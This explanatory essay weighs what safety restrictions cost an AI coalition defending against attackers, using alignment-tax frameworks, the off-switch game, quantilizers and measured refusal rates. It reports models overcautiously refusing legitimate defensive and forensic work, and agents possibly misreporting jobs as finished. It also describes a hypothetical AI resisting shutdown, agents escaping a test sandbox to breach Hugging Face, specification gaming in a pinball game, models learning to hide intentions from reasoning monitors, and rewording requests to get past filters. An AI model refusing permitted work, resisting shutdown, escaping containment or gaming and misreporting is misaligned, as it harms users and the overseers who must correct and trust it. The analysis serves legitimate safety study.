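A commenter on Herd's post thought this argument contradicted itself. If the first attack wins, a protective first move should win too, and if protective moves fail because new AIs keep appearing, an attacker couldn't keep its victory either. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would allow both, but worried that well-meaning people wouldn't use them in time. In a later edit, he changed his forecast to say that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits of their AI.

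The hidden AI must also grow faster than the majority's AI. If it starts with a twentieth of the coalition's capability and the coalition does not grow, it needs between four and five doublings to catch up. If both grow at the same rate, it never catches up. Secrecy should slow the hidden AI, because it has to find machines, energy and raw materials without attracting attention. Herd suggests that it could build underground or far from Earth, but getting there would take resources too. His scenario is more plausible if the coalition limits its AI's self-improvement for safety reasons and the hidden AI has no such limit.

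Eli Tyre, quoted by Herd, says the attacker needs a weapon that either favours offence or depends more on intelligence than on material resources. The attacker must also be able to develop and use it cheaply or quietly. Nuclear weapons favour offence, but they require scarce materials and large facilities, which helps explain why so few states have them. A weapon of similar power that anyone could make in a small laboratory would be far harder for a majority to control.

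### Values that lose because they accept limits

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* whether good values might lose even after researchers have solved alignment. Besides the moral scruples on Christiano's list, he considers people who may lose because they take time to reflect before acting or spend resources making sure their successors share their values.

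Carlsmith's most worrying example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy would let an AI reach the next one 1% faster. Humans would rather use the galaxy for something, and so would an AI that wanted paperclips, so the two might agree not to waste it. A locust would refuse, because burning resources is what it wants. Copying its strategy wouldn't help humans, since they would burn the things they were competing for. During the discussion, Carlsmith came to regret the word "locust" because it makes these agents sound like pests, and suggested "power maximizer" instead.

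An arms race is easier to solve, at least in principle, because both sides would usually prefer to spend less on weapons and would benefit from a reliable agreement. Carlsmith sees no way to reach such an agreement with an agent that values weapons and growth for their own sake. The usual remedy is for everyone else to prevent such agents from arising or becoming powerful, perhaps by banning their creation or limiting military growth and expansion into space.

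This would be a case of the majority acting first. Carlsmith finds it frightening because the controls could become totalitarian or end experiment and discovery. He still thinks the best futures would require considerable control over competition, at least competition involving locust-like values.

Carlsmith admits that his argument unfairly lets him pick the opponent. Among all possible value systems, there may well be one that would beat human values, but nobody has to build it. Hostile agents might also have scruples, or vulnerable people to protect. In his talk, Carlsmith expressed surprise at how confident people were about space warfare. One commenter on the talk put the chance that conflict in space would mostly favour defenders at about 80%, and estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

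He is writing about the very long term, but his point about reflection also applies to more immediate problems, such as a coalition trying to protect its power grid. While the coalition tests a dangerous new technology, a less careful group may already be using it. That group could win even if using the technology was a mistake by its own standards.

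## The case that deference and bounded goals need cost little

Carlsmith's careful coalition loses because caution takes time and uses up resources. But some kinds of caution require little of either, and a well-resourced coalition can sustain some of the more demanding kinds. Christiano thinks an AI can compete hard for money, computers and allies while leaving humans to decide what to do with them. If he is right, restrictions make the coalition only slightly less effective, and it can win with a much smaller lead in resources than it would otherwise need.

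### Which costs extra compute can cover

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, splits the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A *development tax* is what the developer spends on making the model safe, including compute, researchers' time and payments to people who rate its answers. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay before a safe version is ready.

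Leike measures the performance tax as the extra inference compute a safe model needs to match an unsafe one. If the safe model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. A coalition with twenty times the attacker's compute would still have the equivalent of ten times as much after that tax. The tax would have to reach 1,900% to eliminate the lead.

How quickly a coalition reaches such figures depends on *k*, which measures how well quantity converts into strength in the bookkeeping inequality. If restrictions halve an AI's effectiveness, the coalition needs twice the quantity to compensate at *k* = 1 (a 100% tax) and four times the quantity at *k* = 0.5 (a 300% tax). No amount of compute makes up for a refusal, because running a model a thousand times doesn't help if it refuses every time.

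Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. He would tolerate a much higher tax on AI that does safety research, because it isn't competing for customers. Suppose safety research for a new model would cost 1% of the development budget without the tax. A 1,000% tax raises that to 11%, which a developer could still pay. In some circumstances he would accept a model that needed ten or even a hundred times the compute.

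Defending a power grid resembles safety research in that a small price difference doesn't drive users to a rival. No grid operator will switch to a criminal group's AI because it is 10% cheaper. But the coalition's companies also sell AI to pay for their chips, and a 10% price difference matters in that market. A restriction that applies only to the coalition's defensive systems therefore costs it less than one that applies to everything it sells.

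*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready about as soon. Using more compute to make up for lost performance turns a performance problem into a cost problem, which is the kind a richer side can best afford.

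Extra money helps least when the outcome depends on who finishes first. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first AI to reach a certain level improves itself so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but arrives 100 days later, loses. Money can pay for more staff and for running more tests in parallel, but some steps can't start until others finish. OpenAI needed about nine months to align GPT-3, and Leike estimated that reusing data and code had cut this to about three. He warned against expecting the delay to keep shrinking, because more capable models will eventually need new techniques.

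Wealth may also count for less in the scenario Kokotajlo calls "Final Conflict", in which several factions spend almost a decade on propaganda, alliances and intrigue. A poorer faction with better strategic advice can gradually overtake a richer one. Kokotajlo suspects that an AI built to avoid having a large impact would do badly here, since a world leader's adviser is useful only if it has an impact. He thinks the same AI could stay competitive in a gradual economic contest. These are quick judgements, as he admits, but they suggest that how much a bounded goal handicaps an AI depends on the task.

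### What an AI gains by deferring

Deference can improve an AI's decisions, even though waiting for approval delays its actions and sometimes prevents them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a simple model. A robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human, who either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

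Let *U* be the action's value to the human, with zero for switching off. On its own, the robot can only choose whichever option looks better on average, so it expects max(E[*U*], 0), where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. A rational human who knows *U* allows the action when *U* is positive and blocks it when *U* is negative. The result is then max(*U*, 0), which is never less than *U* and never less than zero. The same must hold for the averages:

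$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0)$$

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, a robot loses nothing on average by deferring to a human, and it gains something whenever it thinks its action could turn out either good or bad. They compare the human's decision to free information, which can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

Suppose the coalition's AI finds suspicious software in a substation and is 80% sure that it is an attack. Disconnecting the substation gains 10 points if the software is an attack and loses 20 if it is harmless, because a town loses power for nothing. If the AI acts alone, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If it first asks an engineer who always judges correctly, it can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, because the engineer prevents the mistaken blackout. If the AI is 99% sure, it can expect 9.7 points acting alone and 9.9 asking, so asking adds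 only 0.2 points.

Real engineers make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer a fraction *p* of the time, asking is worth 8 − 12*p* to the AI that is 80% sure, so it should still ask unless the engineer is wrong more than a third of the time. The AI that is 99% sure should act alone if the engineer is wrong more than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's information about what it should do is good enough, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

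For an AI whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, they work out exactly how much it gains by deferring:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 \, E[\dot\pi] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here *μ* is the AI's average estimate of the action's value and *σ* is its uncertainty. The term with *π* measures how strongly the human's willingness to approve depends on the action's actual value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the AI's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile when the AI is unsure and the human is good at telling good actions from bad ones. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), describes the bell curve and the original model of human error as unrealistic in most cases. It solves the game for any pattern of belief and error, and shows that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

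The original game has no penalty for waiting. Suppose the value of stopping the attack falls by one point a minute. The AI that is 80% sure can wait up to five minutes before acting alone becomes the better choice, but the AI that is 99% sure can wait only about twelve seconds. The coalition could avoid much of this loss by authorizing the AI to disconnect a substation immediately and letting the engineer reconnect it. That wouldn't work for irreversible actions.

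An engineer who can't judge the plan at all is no help, even if they answer quickly. If the engineer approves half of all proposals at random, asking is worth only 2 points in the first example, compared with 4 for acting alone. If the engineer approves everything, asking is also worth 4, so the AI loses nothing by deferring, but nobody is protected from its mistakes.

Making an AI doubt itself more makes it readier to accept oversight but also worse at its job. In the model, the AI produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of actions the AI can choose from, which would be very large for a defensive AI.

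The theorem also leaves out any opponent, which limits how well it applies to a contest. It compares an AI that asks with the same AI acting alone. Asking may be the best thing this AI can do for its owners and still leave them weaker than an attacker whose AI has better foresight than they do.

### Deferring to people who make mistakes

Wei Dai's objection to Christiano is that people make all kinds of mistakes compared with an ideal strategist, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that understands its owners' goals and pursues them with superhuman planning, especially if hostile AIs are ready to take advantage. For example, people are likely to misunderstand a subtle strategy, so they couldn't copy it or recognize its value when their own AI proposed it.

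He gives the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. He can tell that the opponent is getting better positions, but he can't work out from this which move to make. All he can do is hand every decision to his own AI that plays simply to win.

Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant requests such as making money while keeping the owner in control of it, or acquiring flexible influence for the owner to use later, rather than instructions like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable." The AI should serve the preferences the owner would have *on reflection*, after thinking the matter through. If the owner would then expect a rival's resources to prove more useful, the AI should pursue the same kind of resources, without the owner having to work out which ones they are.

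Wei Dai suspected that the term's meaning was shifting. In earlier work, Christiano had described AIs with much narrower aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Wei Dai thought Christiano relied on narrow preferences to argue that his AI would be safe, and on much broader ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano answered that he had meant the narrow designs as a step in training. He said the AI people actually used would learn from an even smarter AI and would know as much about valuable resources as any unaligned AI did.

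Neither of them settled what should happen when someone presses the off switch. The AI might resist because it has concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its owner would on reflection want it to keep running. It would then not be deferring in the usual sense, and the engineer in the substation would have no veto. Christiano accepted that people's considered preferences might sometimes favour an AI that doesn't defer, and suggested that developers may want to enforce deference anyway as a precaution. But that would bring back some of the handicap that worried Wei Dai. They also had no clear definition of what a person would want on reflection, and no way to test whether an AI had judged it correctly.

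The chess example supports Christiano more than it first appears to. A player who lets an AI choose every move can still decide whether to play, what to bet and when to resign. A government could set the aims of a cyber defence and keep the power to stop it, without approving each step. That kind of deference would seldom slow the AI down, but it would protect people less than approving each step, because they could only stop what they had noticed.

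### Aiming for a good plan instead of the best one

Restrictions on an AI's goal raise a different problem. An AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market might cause a crash, because its instructions don't rule that out. Jessica Taylor, whose theorem about majorities Christiano relies on, proposed a design called a *quantilizer* while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, each weighted by how likely the person is to take it. It ranks them by how well they should serve the goal and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. At *q* = 1 it imitates people. As *q* approaches zero, it comes closer to choosing the best action that any of them might take.

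This puts a limit on the harm it can do. If people choose an action *a* with probability *D*(*a*), keeping only the best fraction *q* raises that probability to at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that the action causes, which the goal may have left out. Adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing *a*. At *q* = 0.01, its expected harm is at most 100 times the ordinary level. If one ordinary action in a million leads to disaster, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in ten thousand. Taylor also proved that no other method guarantees the same limit and serves the goal better.

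A one-in-ten-thousand risk is small for a single decision, but over a thousand independent decisions it could reach almost 10%. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee disappears if ordinary actions can have both unlimited benefits and unlimited harms that the goal leaves out. These benefits and harms might balance out across people's actions, while the quantilizer happens to select the harmful ones.

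Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer tasks in which the stated goal differed from the real one. In a pinball game, an AI that maximized its score trapped the ball between two bumpers and left it bouncing there. The quantilizers did better than the maximizing AI on the real goal in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one and did somewhat worse in the other two.

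A quantilizer's limit on harm also limits its chance of winning a contest. Suppose that winning takes a plan that people would come up with only once in a thousand tries. Even if a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 ranks that plan first, it picks the plan only 10% of the time, because the plan makes up a tenth of the actions it chooses from. If the plan is a one-in-a-million idea, the chance falls to one in ten thousand. The coalition could set *q* to one in a million so that the quantilizer picks the plan every time, but the limit on harm would then be a million times the ordinary level. If the ordinary risk is one in a million, that limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

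Running extra copies is a poor way around this. If twenty quantilizers with *q* = 0.01 act independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one picks the one-in-a-thousand plan, but together they could do up to 2,000 times the harm of one ordinary action. A single quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 would pick that plan every time and could do at most 1,000 times the harm.

The compute required also grows quickly. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says the natural way to build a quantilizer is to have a model that imitates people generate many possible actions, then choose among the best. At *q* = 0.01, this takes about a hundred attempts per action and yields less than seven bits of optimization power. Twenty times the compute would add only about 4.3 bits. The post concludes that a bigger model, trained for longer, would probably be a better use of the money. It also warns that rarer imitated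 actions deserve less trust, since the model may be imitating something other than a well-meaning person. One commenter suggested training a second model on the selected actions, which might avoid most of the extra compute at run time.

How much a bounded goal handicaps the coalition depends largely on whose actions count as ordinary. A plan that occurs to one member of the public in a million might occur to one experienced grid engineer in fifty. A quantilizer that imitates such engineers could find it with *q* = 0.02, which limits expected harm to 50 times the engineers' ordinary level. Experts already repair software, isolate infected machines and restore power, so a bounded goal may handicap the coalition very little in this kind of work. The handicap would be much greater against an attack that no expert has ever had to stop.

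## What safety restrictions have been measured to cost

Routine defensive work may suit a bounded goal, but AI models refuse a surprising amount of it. Defenders have to ask how malicious code works, as do the people who write it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused defenders' requests. Those measurements and the investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face give some idea of how effective a defender remains under safety restrictions. Safety training and monitoring have separate drawbacks, and more compute helps with some of these much more than it helps with refusals.

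### Refusals in a defence competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams protect live computer systems while professional hackers attack them. Campbell and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI studied 2,390 legitimate requests for help from the contest. AI models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

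Refusal rates were highest for some of the most urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about *system hardening* (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into), 34.3% about analysing malicious software, 22.7% about finding weaknesses and 18.9% about responding to an incident. They refused no requests about reading logs, which are a computer's records of what has happened on it.

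These refusal rates compound when a job has several steps. A defensive AI might have to respond to an incident, analyse the malicious software and harden the machine. If each step is refused at the study's rate and the refusals are independent, the AI completes the whole job only 30% of the time (0.811 × 0.657 × 0.562). If the refusals tend to fall on the same incidents, it could complete up to 56%. A student who is refused can reword the question or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues worry that an autonomous AI agent will do neither, and may report the job as finished while the system is still exposed.

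Telling the models that the work was authorized seemed to make them more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that contained such a claim, for example that the student was on the "blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of the others. Attackers often pretend to be security researchers, so the models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attacks. Rewording the requests to remove the claims lowered the refusal rate on the same tasks from 21.8% to 13.7%.

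But the study doesn't report sending the original requests again unchanged. A model's answers can vary between attempts, so some refused requests might have succeeded the second time anyway. The highest refusal rate is also uncertain. The models refused half of the requests that combined a claim of authority with a word such as "exploit" or "payload", but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

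Avoiding suspicious words wouldn't help defenders much. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of eleven attack-related words and 11.2% of the rest. But only about one request in twenty contained such a word, so nearly nine in ten refused requests had none. Campbell and colleagues also trained programs to predict refusals. Given one refused and one accepted request, a program that used the overall meaning of the text identified the refused one 83% of the time. A program that used only attack words and claims of authority was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

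All these rates are probably too high. The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to" or "could be misused for", which can also appear in a helpful answer that ends with a warning. In a sample of 200 answers, this method counted 50% as refusals, while three of the researchers who read the answers counted 35%. If the method overcounted by the same proportion throughout, the overall refusal rate would be about 8.5%, and the AI with the three-step job would finish it about 46% of the time instead of 30%.

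The models also date from 2024, and the study covered only single questions and answers, without follow-up. Campbell and colleagues describe a comparison between teams' refusal rates and their competition scores but give no result. Their study therefore shows that models refused legitimate work, but not that any team did worse because of it.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in tested much newer models in a real emergency. OpenAI's models were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an AI must turn known software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had relaxed their refusals and switched off its usual filters. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers. An internal research model did most of this, according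 to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They obtained some test answers, but these belonged to a different test, CyberGym, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*.

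Hugging Face's own AI monitoring detected the attack. The staff then asked Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to help reconstruct it from logs, and the models "refused a large part of that work", according to the company's report, quoted by Forlini. Log analysis was the only kind of task that the models in the student competition never refused, but Hugging Face's logs were full of real attack commands. Campbell and colleagues also put each request into the first category it matched and checked log analysis last, so requests that mentioned malware or a breach went into other categories. The zero refusal rate for log analysis therefore applies mainly to harmless logs.

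The refusals mostly delayed Hugging Face's staff, who probably lost little in quality by switching to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Running it in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own computers.

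Without a substitute, the delay could have been much longer. The consultancy LRQA points out that there is no evidence ordinary forensic methods would have failed, but Hugging Face says its AI did in hours what usually takes days. If the usual method took three days and the AI took six hours, losing the AI would have made the investigation take twelve times as long. That may be tolerable after an attack has ended, but an attacker who still has access can use the extra time.

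It is less clear whether the refusals affected the attack itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that the intruder got everything it wanted before GLM-5.2 read the records, and that GLM-5.2 didn't identify the culprit. But OpenAI says Hugging Face's staff and agents detected and stopped the activity. Neither account suggests that refusals let the intruder in.

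Most of the evidence about the refusals comes from Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in the story because its business depends on open models (The Decoder, *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*). The research groups METR and Redwood Research also investigated the incident, but at OpenAI's request they looked only at events from 7 to 13 July, and Fortune (2026) reports that they concentrated on how the agents worked together.

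Other users have had similar trouble, though. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis, so he misses any improvements in them. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Claude Fable 5 refused to proofread his article about the incident and passed him to a less capable model. Filters can therefore leave defenders with a weaker model even when they don't stop the work.

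AI companies set these filters partly under government pressure. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and its more powerful relative Mythos 5, after reports that Fable's safeguards on hacking could be bypassed. A month later, David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, complained that such safeguards had hurt Hugging Face's defence. Companies that get into trouble when an attacker gets through have a strong reason to make their filters strict, even if this blocks many defenders.

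### Letting defenders past the filters

A student who claims to be on the blue team offers no proof. Vetted-access programmes solve this by checking users before relaxing the filters for them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced one in February, five months before the break-in, and Anthropic also had a programme for vetted defenders. One could therefore reply to Hugging Face that a legitimate way past the filters already existed and the company hadn't used it.

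That reply is only partly convincing. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the break-in, which suggests that Hugging Face wasn't a member before. But the models that refused were Anthropic's, and PromptArmor, a security company, says Anthropic's programme covers Opus and Sonnet but not Fable 5. Membership in Anthropic's programme might have helped with one of the two models Hugging Face tried.

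Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading AI company offered legitimate investigators a verified way around the filters. But such programmes do exist, at least for users who join before they need help. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a review of the break-in for the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, thinks defenders shouldn't rely on these programmes in an emergency. Writing for SANS, a security training organization, he recommends that they test an open-weight model beforehand.

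An open-weight fallback has its own drawback, because attackers can download the same model. After the break-in, the chip company Nvidia and others argued that defenders need open models they can run and adapt themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open access could just as easily help attackers more than defenders in areas where attackers already have a strong advantage.

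A coalition could avoid many emergency refusals by approving its power companies, hospitals and security teams in advance. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that earlier in 2026 OpenAI began releasing its hacking-related capabilities only to trusted defenders, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. This kind of restriction can even help the coalition, because it withholds a tool from attackers while defenders keep it. But Brockman adds that other companies have since released open-weight models with such capabilities, which reduces the benefit. Attackers also have reason to steal approved accounts, and the intruder at Hugging Face collected several sets of credentials.

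Comparing Anthropic's models could directly measure how much the filters reduce performance. Anthropic reserves its most capable hacking models for programmes such as Project Glasswing, while Fable, the public relative of Mythos, has strict safeguards. Willison says Fable is more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn a software flaw into a working attack, but he gives no rates. A fair test would give both models the same defensive tasks and count how many each completed.

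Ordinary test scores are a poor measure of how much safety restrictions reduce performance, because it is hard to tell a cautious model from a less capable one. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than the older Opus 4.6, and it often stopped early after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. Stopping early could reflect caution, an effort to save computing power or misjudgement.

### What safety training takes away

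Safety training can weaken a model's abilities, whereas a filter only blocks access to them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of this effect in chatbots. They found that training models on people's judgements of their answers made them worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Of the remedies they tried, merging the parameters of different models worked best.

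Later work concentrates on *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change in reasoning ability as

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$$

where *J_r* is the model's performance on reasoning tasks, *θ*₀ stands for its parameters before safety training and *θ* for its parameters afterwards. If the result is negative, the model has paid a *safety tax*. This is a like-for-like comparison, because everything except the safety training stays the same.

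*Safety Tax* (2025) reports large losses in reasoning accuracy when models that had become less safe through reasoning training were then trained to be safer. Training on DirectRefusal, a set of refusals, lowered accuracy by 15.16 points for the model DeepSeek32B and by 14.64 points for another model, LIMO. Training on a different dataset, SafeChain, reduced reasoning accuracy less but also restored less safety.

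Suppose a coalition's model solved 80% of its tasks before safety training and 65% afterwards. Its retained effectiveness is 65/80, or about 81%. Under the bookkeeping inequality, the coalition would need about 1.2 times the resources to compensate at *k* = 1 and about 1.5 times at *k* = 0.5. A coalition with twenty times the attacker's compute could compensate in either case.

Much of the loss may come from training on safety examples that differ from the model's own reasoning. Developers usually take these examples from people or from another AI model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to rewrite them to resemble the reasoning of the model being trained. Compared with ordinary training, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with the safety dataset DirectRefusal and by 21.2% with R1-ACT. Models lost more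 ability when the examples were less like their own reasoning.

These gains are relative to another method of safety training, so they don't prove that the models recovered all their original ability. The 2025 survey found that even the best earlier methods left a slight loss, and it defined the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice. *SAVeR²* treats the tax as avoidable. It proposes training on moderately difficult examples and rewarding answers whose quality can be verified. If a method like this works on the largest models, a coalition could pay for the training once and use the result in every copy of the model.

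### Monitoring and readable reasoning

The burden of monitoring is harder to quantify. OpenAI did not say how much its stricter controls after the break-in slowed its research. Monitoring also requires staff to be available at all times. Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious warning now reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, so somebody must always be on call.

More sensitive monitoring would also produce more false alarms. According to Lee, the intruder's early probing at Hugging Face set off only signals that were each too weak to pass on to a person. A lower threshold might have exposed the attack sooner, but staff would have had to check many more harmless events. The coalition can use extra copies of its AI to sort the warnings, as Hugging Face did, but it still needs people for the decisions it doesn't want to leave to AI.

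Some monitoring depends on reading a model's written reasoning. If the reasoning reveals a plan to cheat, developers could train the model until such plans no longer appear. Beth Barnes of METR, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, praises OpenAI for not doing this, because a model might learn to hide its bad intentions instead of giving them up. She accepts that OpenAI's models may misbehave more openly as a result. Developers who keep reasoning readable therefore give up a tempting way to improve a model's behaviour, although Barnes doesn't estimate how much performance they lose.

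### Which losses more compute can repair

| Restriction | Measured loss | Setting | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, all defensive requests | 12.2% of requests, probably an overcount | Student competition, 2024 models (Campbell and colleagues) | 2026 |
| Refusals, system hardening | 43.8% of requests | Same competition | 2026 |
| Refusals, malware analysis | 34.3% of requests | Same competition | 2026 |
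| Refusals when users claim authority | 21.8%, against 11.6% without a claim | Same competition | 2026 |
| Refusals during a real investigation | "A large part" of the work; no figure for lost time | Hugging Face, using Opus and Fable (Forlini) | 2026 |
| Training on refusals | 15.16 and 14.64 points of reasoning accuracy | DeepSeek32B and LIMO (*Safety Tax*) | 2025 |
| Stricter controls on research systems | Slower research; no figure | OpenAI after the break-in (OpenAI) | 2026 |

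Extra compute is most useful when safety training has made a model less accurate and somebody can check its answers. If the training cut the share of tasks a model solves per attempt from 80% to 65%, two independent attempts would raise it to about 88%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so the gain would be smaller. A rich coalition can still afford many attempts and more AI monitors, but it can't use money to remove the delay when an urgent decision has to wait for a person.

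If one copy of a model refuses a request, the other copies will too, but rewording the request sometimes helps. In the student competition, removing claims of authority from requests that contained them eliminated about 37% of the refusals those requests had received. A coalition could have its spare copies try different wordings until one worked, but attackers use the same method to get forbidden help, so a system that did this automatically would weaken its own safeguards.

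Changing a restriction is cheaper and safer than running more copies of a model that still has it. If a developer lifts a mistaken refusal for an approved power company, every copy the company runs can do the work at once. The developer has to make this change before an attack and apply it to the models the company will use.

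## How many copies of a weaker AI match a stronger one

In the bookkeeping inequality, whether a coalition with twenty times the attacker's resources leads or trails depends on *k*, which describes how well quantity converts into strength. Nobody has measured *k* for a fight between AI systems, but measurements of how extra compute affects AI performance in board games, programming and simulated cyberattacks give a rough idea of its size.

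### Twice the compute wins two games in three

The cleanest measurements come from Hex, a board game in which players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AI models with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself, then played saved versions of them against each other, 1,024 games per pair. Except among the very weakest and the very best players, ten times the training compute raised a player's rating by about 500 points on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which the gap between two ratings gives each player's chance of winning. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three.

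A simple lottery gives almost the same result. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two times in three. Jones, who credits Christiano with pointing this out, suggests that each Hex player may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that whoever picks the better strategy wins. He acknowledges that the resemblance could be a coincidence.

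In the lottery, the odds of winning equal the ratio of compute, so *k* is 1. A coalition with twenty times the attacker's compute would win 20 games out of 21, or 95%, the same share that Taylor's theorem guarantees. If a restriction halves the coalition's effective compute, its odds fall from 20:1 to 10:1, and it wins 91% of the games. Doubling its compute restores the original odds. The slope is slightly steeper in Hex, where each tenfold increase in compute adds 500 Elo points. The odds there grow as the compute ratio to the power 1.25, so a coalition with twenty times the compute would win almost 98% of the games.

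These figures are for training compute. In the middle of a conflict, a coalition is more likely to have spare running compute. Jones measured how well one replaces the other. A player with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the running compute to play equally well. At that rate, twenty times the running compute would make up for having about a thirteenth of the training compute. But the benefit of extra running compute eventually levelled off. Jones also used the extra compute to let a single player search more possible moves, and didn't test whether a group of separate players could get the same benefit.

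*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In all three games, both players see the whole board and follow the same rules, so neither can surprise the other with a hidden attack. Using Elo ratings also means assuming that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, and it may fail in hacking, where a method that gets past one defence can be useless against another.

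### A hundred tries at a 2% chance

The simplest way to use many copies of an AI is to give them all the same problem. If each copy succeeds with probability *p* and the *n* tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each copy of a weaker AI independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 copies succeeds is 87%. It would take 35 such copies to match one stronger AI that succeeds half the time. Later copies add less than earlier ones. The first 50 give a 64% chance of success, and the next 50 raise it by only 23 points.

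*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach, known as *repeated sampling*, with up to 10,000 tries per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one try each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one try. Five tries by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6%, compared with 26.7% for one try by the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost about a fifth as much. Developers have since replaced all these models, but more tries still raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

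DeepSeek's results fell far short of what the formula predicts. With a 15.9% chance of fixing each fault on every try, it would have fixed 58% of them in five tries and practically all in 250. But some faults were much harder for it than others, so many of the extra tries went to faults it had already fixed or had almost no chance of fixing. A coalition that knows only its AI's average success rate will therefore overestimate how much extra copies would help.

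If *p* is zero, extra copies don't help. Brown and colleagues gave the small Pythia models 10,000 tries at each problem in a programming set, and none of the models solved any. Another small model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of the problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. A short test can't tell these situations apart, because a model with a 5% chance of succeeding on each try still has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row.

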